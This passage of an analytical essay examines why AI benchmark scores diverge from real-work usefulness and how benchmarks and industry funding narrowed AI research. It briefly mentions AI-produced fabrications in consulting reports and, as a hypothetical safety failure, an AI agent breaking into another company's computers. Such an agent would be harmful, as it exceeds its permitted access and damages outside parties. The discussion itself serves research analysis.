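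Slow adoption is a popular explanation because earlier technologies took so long to raise productivity. In 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factory owners had rearranged their buildings around the new motors. Companies may need a similar reorganisation to benefit from AI. But slow adoption can't explain why AI failed at the RLI or at Epoch's tasks, because the testers had already given it the work. Slow adoption matters most for tasks that AI can do well but that people still do without it.

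People also need time to check AI's work, even when it is good, and a company that skips the checking takes a risk. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered two reports to governments in Australia and Canada that turned out to contain fabrications. Checking can also overwhelm the people who do it. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports in January 2026 after worthless AI-written ones took up too much of their time.

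A small calculation shows how the quality of AI's work and the cost of checking it interact. Let t be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, c the time needed to instruct the AI and check its work, and q the chance that the work is acceptable. If the person does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − q) × t.

AI saves time only if q is greater than c/t. For a task that takes two hours by hand:

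| Chance of acceptable work (q) | Expected time if checking takes 30 minutes | Expected time if checking takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 126 minutes | 186 minutes |
| 50% | 90 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 90% | 42 minutes | 102 minutes |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

An AI that succeeds half of the time can make one person a quarter faster and another a quarter slower. This kind of slowdown may have occurred in METR's first trial, where the programmers could do the work quickly themselves and had to check the AI's work against high standards. Someone who can judge a logo at a glance may benefit even from an AI that usually fails. The formula gives failed work no value, although people can often reuse part of it.

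The calculation also suggests that the causes of the gap change as models improve. While q is low, better models save a lot of time. Once q is near 100 per cent, almost all the remaining time is spent on checking, and a company gains more from faster checking than from a more capable model. Coding may already be approaching that point in some companies, but the GDPx scores suggest that finance and law are far from it.

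### Whether the gap is closing

Fixed sets of real tasks show AI catching up. The best score on the RLI rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, while the tasks and the standard for acceptable work stayed the same. METR's two trials also suggest progress, since programmers who were slower with AI in early 2025 were probably faster with it by the end of the year. New benchmarks can give the opposite impression because their designers choose tasks that current models can't do. A low score on GDPx in November 2026 is therefore compatible with rapid progress on the work in older tests.

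The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark scores and performance at real work is widening. He compares METR's time horizons with OpenAI's data on the tasks its employees give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected from benchmarks. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which benchmark designers tend to avoid.

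This evidence is important because it comes from daily use at a company with a strong incentive to make AI work. But employees choose what to delegate, and they are likely to try harder tasks as models improve. The success rate on tasks of a given length could therefore stay flat even if the AI had become more capable. The data also cover only four months at one company. To find out whether the models had improved at this work, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same sample of its employees' tasks.

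Scores on general benchmarks seem to predict which models will be more useful. Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon tied just behind them. In November, these four models scored 21.3, 20.8, 17.9 and 17.1 per cent respectively on the RLI, which is consistent with their order on the index. The differences could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The longer trend is more convincing, because each model that set an RLI record was also among the highest scorers on general benchmarks at the time.

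Easier tests may also give early warning of progress on harder ones. OpenAI's models won about 35 per cent of the comparisons on GDPval in September 2025. On the RLI, AI could do only 4 per cent of the freelance projects in February 2026, but the best model reached a level similar to the GDPval result by November, some 14 months after that result. Anyone who dismissed the GDPval scores because of the low RLI score in February would have underestimated the progress that followed. However, this is a single pair of benchmarks with different scoring rules, so it doesn't show that 14 months is a typical delay.

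It is much harder to predict when AI will be good enough for a particular job. Early in 2026 the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried AI on some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he describes an AI agent that copied part of an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site but handled the footnotes badly. He put the chance that AI could do the whole transfer, even very slowly, at 10 per cent by the end of 2026 and 50 per cent by mid-2028.

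## How benchmarks and money change what researchers study

Trials and audits can test only the systems that somebody chose to build, and benchmarks and money may affect that choice. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employees who earn bonuses for measured tasks may neglect unmeasured ones. Researchers who earn credit for high scores may likewise neglect ideas that don't yet score well. Some of the rapid progress on today's benchmarks could then come from effort diverted from methods that would have been more useful later.

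### Datasets, topics and companies

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers on the same task rely on the same data. They took records of 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from Papers With Code, a website that collects published results. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure inequality of income. If researchers use n datasets x₁ … xₙ times, the coefficient, corrected for small samples, is

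ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / [2(n − 1) × Σ xᵢ].

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they use only one. If they use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the other three 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. In the example, the same rise would take the most-used dataset from about 62 uses in 100 to 70. Concentration grew more slowly in language research.

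On most tasks, the majority of papers used data created for a different task. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of recognising objects, but researchers also use it to test programs that generate images. Koch said in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, that datasets from about 12 institutions accounted for at least half of all uses. He stressed that the study didn't show whether this had harmed research.

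The coefficient can rise even if researchers don't give up any datasets. If a task has four datasets and researchers use each one 25 times, the coefficient is 0. If four new datasets then appear and each is used once, it rises to 0.53, although the task now has more variety. Some of the measured increase could therefore come from little-used new datasets in a growing field. Meta closed Papers With Code in 2025, which makes it harder to extend the count to recent years.

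Klinger et al. (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied topics instead of datasets. They collected AI papers from a large public archive and used software to group words that tend to appear together into several hundred topics. They measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Because the number of papers was growing fast, unpopular topics may have attracted more work each year even as the overall mix stayed the same.

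Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company co-author covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, computer vision, advertising and computer hardware, while universities did more on health, ethics and law. The difference in breadth was less clear when they compared individual organisations. Only 5 of their 18 estimates were more than twice their standard errors, though all five showed companies to be narrower. Stanford, MIT and other leading American universities were also among the narrowest organisations.

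Papers with a company co-author received about twice as many citations as other papers, after adjusting for topic. Companies may therefore have more influence on the field than their share of papers suggests. The difference in citations could also arise because companies do better work or choose better-known partners, and Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

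MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who documented how far companies had overtaken universities:

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences (at least one industry co-author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
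| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks (alone or with universities) | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Companies contributed to a minority of the papers but to nearly all the leading results, probably because they had more computing power. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024 to industry.

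None of these studies tested whether benchmarks caused the changes. High salaries and access to chips would attract researchers to companies even without leaderboards. A 2026 study by Hao and colleagues is less relevant here because it concerns the effect of AI tools on science rather than the effect of benchmarks on AI research. After analyzing 41 million papers, they reported that AI tools increase individual scientists' output but narrow the range of topics that scientists collectively study.

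### How deep learning became dominant

Koch and Peterson (2024) offer an explanation for the narrowing in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank.

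Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and deep networks gained more accuracy from extra data and computing power than other methods did. But large networks are hard to explain, so researchers found it harder to judge them by theory and relied even more on their scores. The safest way to publish a new record was to improve the best existing network slightly. Companies with lots of data and chips gained influence, and they preferred this predictable kind of progress. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that more data and computing power at least guaranteed some improvement, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

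*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which tells a similar history, calls the relationship a symbiosis. It says the relationship led to very fast progress but less exploration of methods with other strengths.

Researchers also changed how they presented results. In the early years of machine learning, many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data looked good on such a graph even if its final accuracy was unremarkable. Later papers mostly replaced these graphs with tables of final accuracy.

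Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after its researchers let outsiders choose the goals, and largely because they did. Benchmarks let researchers agree on what worked without waiting for a theory of why, but the researchers gave up some of the efficiency and explainability that other methods offered.

The history of AI from 1987 to 2011 suggests that benchmarks alone don't lead to a single dominant method. Researchers used benchmarks during those years, yet decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks all remained competitive. Deep learning took over only when large datasets and suitable chips became available. It might have done so even without benchmarks, because it worked. But if the field had given more credit for explanations, more people would probably have kept working on the alternatives.

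### Did benchmarks delay better methods?

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a 2026 conference paper by Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and ten co-authors, gives examples of useful methods that the field neglected. In the late 1990s, many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. According to the paper, SVMs appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time, so the choice was reasonable but misleading. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. Other researchers largely ignored it for about a decade, though it later became part of widely used voice assistants.

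The scores weren't always so discouraging. In an MNIST comparison published by Yann LeCun and three colleagues in 1998, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and the best SVM 0.8 per cent. Koch and Peterson mention other reasons for the shift. Training a neural network took a lot of trial and error and could end in a poor solution, while SVMs had attractive mathematical guarantees. Neural networks were also slow to train on ordinary processors, and custom chips were too expensive.

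AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network LeCun built in 1989, but it was about 6,000 times as large. Judging research differently wouldn't have made such a large network affordable in 1997. More patient researchers might have made the breakthrough as soon as graphics processors were easy enough to program, a few years before 2012, but probably not as early as 1997.

Machine translation is a similar case. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco described a neural approach in 1997, but for years the best systems used statistics from large collections of translated text. Researchers had spent a long time tuning these systems, and anyone with a new approach had to repeat much of that work to compete. *Position* calls this a tax on new approaches but doesn't claim that benchmarks prevented neural translation.

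The usual score, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in 2006 that BLEU could rate a rule-based system lower than human judges did, so it may have discouraged some good work. But it did show the advantage of neural translation once the method worked. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google scored 34.8 on an English-to-French test with a group of neural networks, compared with 33.3 for a statistical system. Each network took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors. Researchers in 1997 didn't have comparable computing power, which again explains most of the delay.

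Computer chess is a better example of a measure that changed the direction of research. The historian Nathan Ensmenger described it in *Is chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012). Geneticists had learned about heredity in general from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, and many AI researchers hoped to learn about intelligence in the same way from chess. Tournaments gave them a clear measure of success. But in the 1970s, programs that searched every possible move to a certain depth began to beat programs that considered only promising moves, as human players do. Developers concentrated on faster and deeper search. IBM's Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it revealed little about how people think.

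In this case computers were powerful enough, and their speed made the diversion possible. Tournament results measured chess ability well but measured progress towards understanding intelligence poorly. It is less clear that tournaments delayed a better chess program. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions. But it used thousands of specialised chips to produce its practice games, which nobody could have done in the 1970s.

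### When a measured goal misleads

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue more generally that aiming for an ambitious goal can be a poor way to reach it, because the necessary steps may look nothing like the goal. Lehman, also a co-author of *Position*, had tested the idea with Stanley in an experiment published in 2011. Simulated robots had to find their way through a maze, and a program repeatedly varied the neural networks that controlled them, keeping the most successful ones.

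One version of the program kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. In a difficult maze, this favoured robots that had entered dead ends near the exit, and the program solved the maze in 3 of 40 attempts. Another version ignored the exit, kept robots that had finished somewhere new, and succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts.

A benchmark can mislead researchers in the same way if a promising method has to get worse results before it gets better ones. But rewarding novelty worked well partly because the maze was enclosed, so the robots eventually ran out of useless places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, neither version did well. Research resembles the open maze, since an idea can be new and useless in endless ways. Measuring distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line would also have helped, because robots would no longer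 have scored well for entering dead ends.

Gustavo Manso studied how an employer should pay someone to explore in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). A simplified example with invented numbers shows why time matters. Suppose a familiar method succeeds in half of all years. A new method has a 30 per cent chance of working every year and a 70 per cent chance of never working. After trying it for one year, a researcher knows which is true and can go back to the familiar method if necessary. Over T years, the researcher can expect 0.5T successes from the familiar method alone, or

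0.3 + 0.65 × (T − 1)

successes from trying the new one first.

| Years (T) | Familiar method only | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

Trying the new method is worthwhile over three years or more, but a researcher who might lose their job after one bad year will choose the familiar one. Manso concludes that an employer who wants to encourage exploration should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for later success. The later payment matters because tolerating failure alone would also protect people who did no work.

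He also finds that timely feedback encourages innovation. A benchmark can therefore help someone explore by showing early whether an idea is worth pursuing. But it discourages exploration when a funder or conference uses the first score to decide whether the work should continue.

### Scientists with more time

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect among American biologists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funded scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. If it did not renew their appointment, it still supported them for a while. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, usually gave shorter grants for specific projects.

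The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. The HHMI scientists then published 39 per cent more papers overall, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They were also more likely to move into new topics.

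They also had 35 per cent more failures, meaning papers that received fewer citations than any of their earlier work. But they published 39 per cent more papers overall, so one would expect about that many more failures, and the increase isn't strong evidence that they took more risks. Their extra successes and changes of topic are more persuasive evidence of that.

The study can't isolate the effect of a longer horizon, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money and prestige. HHMI's selectors may also have recognised promise that didn't yet show in publication records. Since everyone in the study was already an outstanding scientist, the results don't show what would happen if funders gave the same freedom to a whole field.

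### Research on safety and interpretability

*Position* bases its case for exploration on exaptation, a term from biology for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Bones from the jaws of early vertebrates, for example, became part of the mammalian ear. Similarly, graphics processors were made for video games and later used for neural networks, and U-Net, a network designed to analyse medical images, became a core part of programs that generate pictures. People can find a new use for an idea only if someone has preserved it until then. The paper argues that benchmarks make this harder by drawing support away from work whose value isn't yet visible.

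*Position* argues that this is most serious for research on whether AI systems are safe, aligned with human values and interpretable (people can understand how they work). People have to decide what counts as safe or aligned, and they disagree, whereas a photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed. According to the paper, researchers have decades of evidence that better scores accompany greater capability, but no such evidence that they accompany greater safety. If researchers adopt a measure too early, they may make rapid progress towards whichever definition caught on first.

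Such disagreements also arise over fairness, and more accurate scoring can't settle which kind of equality matters most. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that some reasonable criteria for fair predictions conflict. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime, and 50 of 100 people in one group do so, compared with 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, it identifies 80 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. It must then wrongly flag 10 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend (20 per cent), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent).

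In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely it correlated with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, so a company could train a larger model in the usual way and report the higher safety score as progress on safety.

The improvement can still be real despite the correlation, since a more capable model may give more truthful answers. But the correlation means the benchmark gives researchers little reason to study safety separately. Ren and colleagues recommend tests on which models don't improve simply by becoming more capable. Such tests would direct effort towards problems that ordinary AI development is unlikely to solve, though a low correlation with capability doesn't by itself make a test a good measure of safety.

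*Position* seems to draw too sharp a contrast between capability and safety. People can often agree on specific safety failures, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, even if they don't share a definition of safety. Capability can also be hard to define, as the disputes over reasoning benchmarks show. *Position* accepts that safety research needs measurements and objects mainly to using them to decide which work survives.

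It proposes fairly modest changes. Conferences could accept some papers for high benchmark scores and others for originality, and choose randomly among papers of nearly equal quality. Funders could support unconventional work for a limited time and later review the results.

*Position* concedes that nobody can observe the innovations that benchmarks prevented. Its main examples are all neglected ideas that eventually succeeded, which leaves out the many that deserved neglect. It compares exploration to protecting biodiversity, which makes sense even if nobody knows which species will prove useful. It also claims that being wrong would cause only some inefficiency. But money and researchers are limited, so spending more on ideas that can't yet be tested could delay safety methods that already show results.

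### How shared tests help newcomers

Before AI had shared benchmarks, according to Koch and Peterson, rival groups held many different theories of intelligence and had no way to settle their disagreements. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded, and some looked for signs of nervousness when researchers presented their results. Well-connected laboratories received large grants year after year.

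A shared test gave a less fashionable method a chance. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won decisively. AlexNet and the first successful neural translation systems later convinced sceptics in much the same way.

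Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students could read a given paper, study its code and judge it in detail, while a benchmark lets many other people see what the paper contributed. Common datasets also save small laboratories the cost of collecting their own. Some concentration on the same datasets is useful because results on a hundred different ones would be very hard to compare.

But a shared test helps newcomers only if they can afford to compete. AlexNet's developers needed two graphics processors, while a company that wants to build a leading language model today needs billions of dollars. Small contests can partly lower this barrier. In 2024 Keller Jordan started a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips, and he used it to demonstrate a new training method called Muon. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a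 version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The contest was a useful test of Muon because the method's advantage was already visible in a small model. Someone with a method that helps only very large models would still have to persuade a rich company to pay for the first test.
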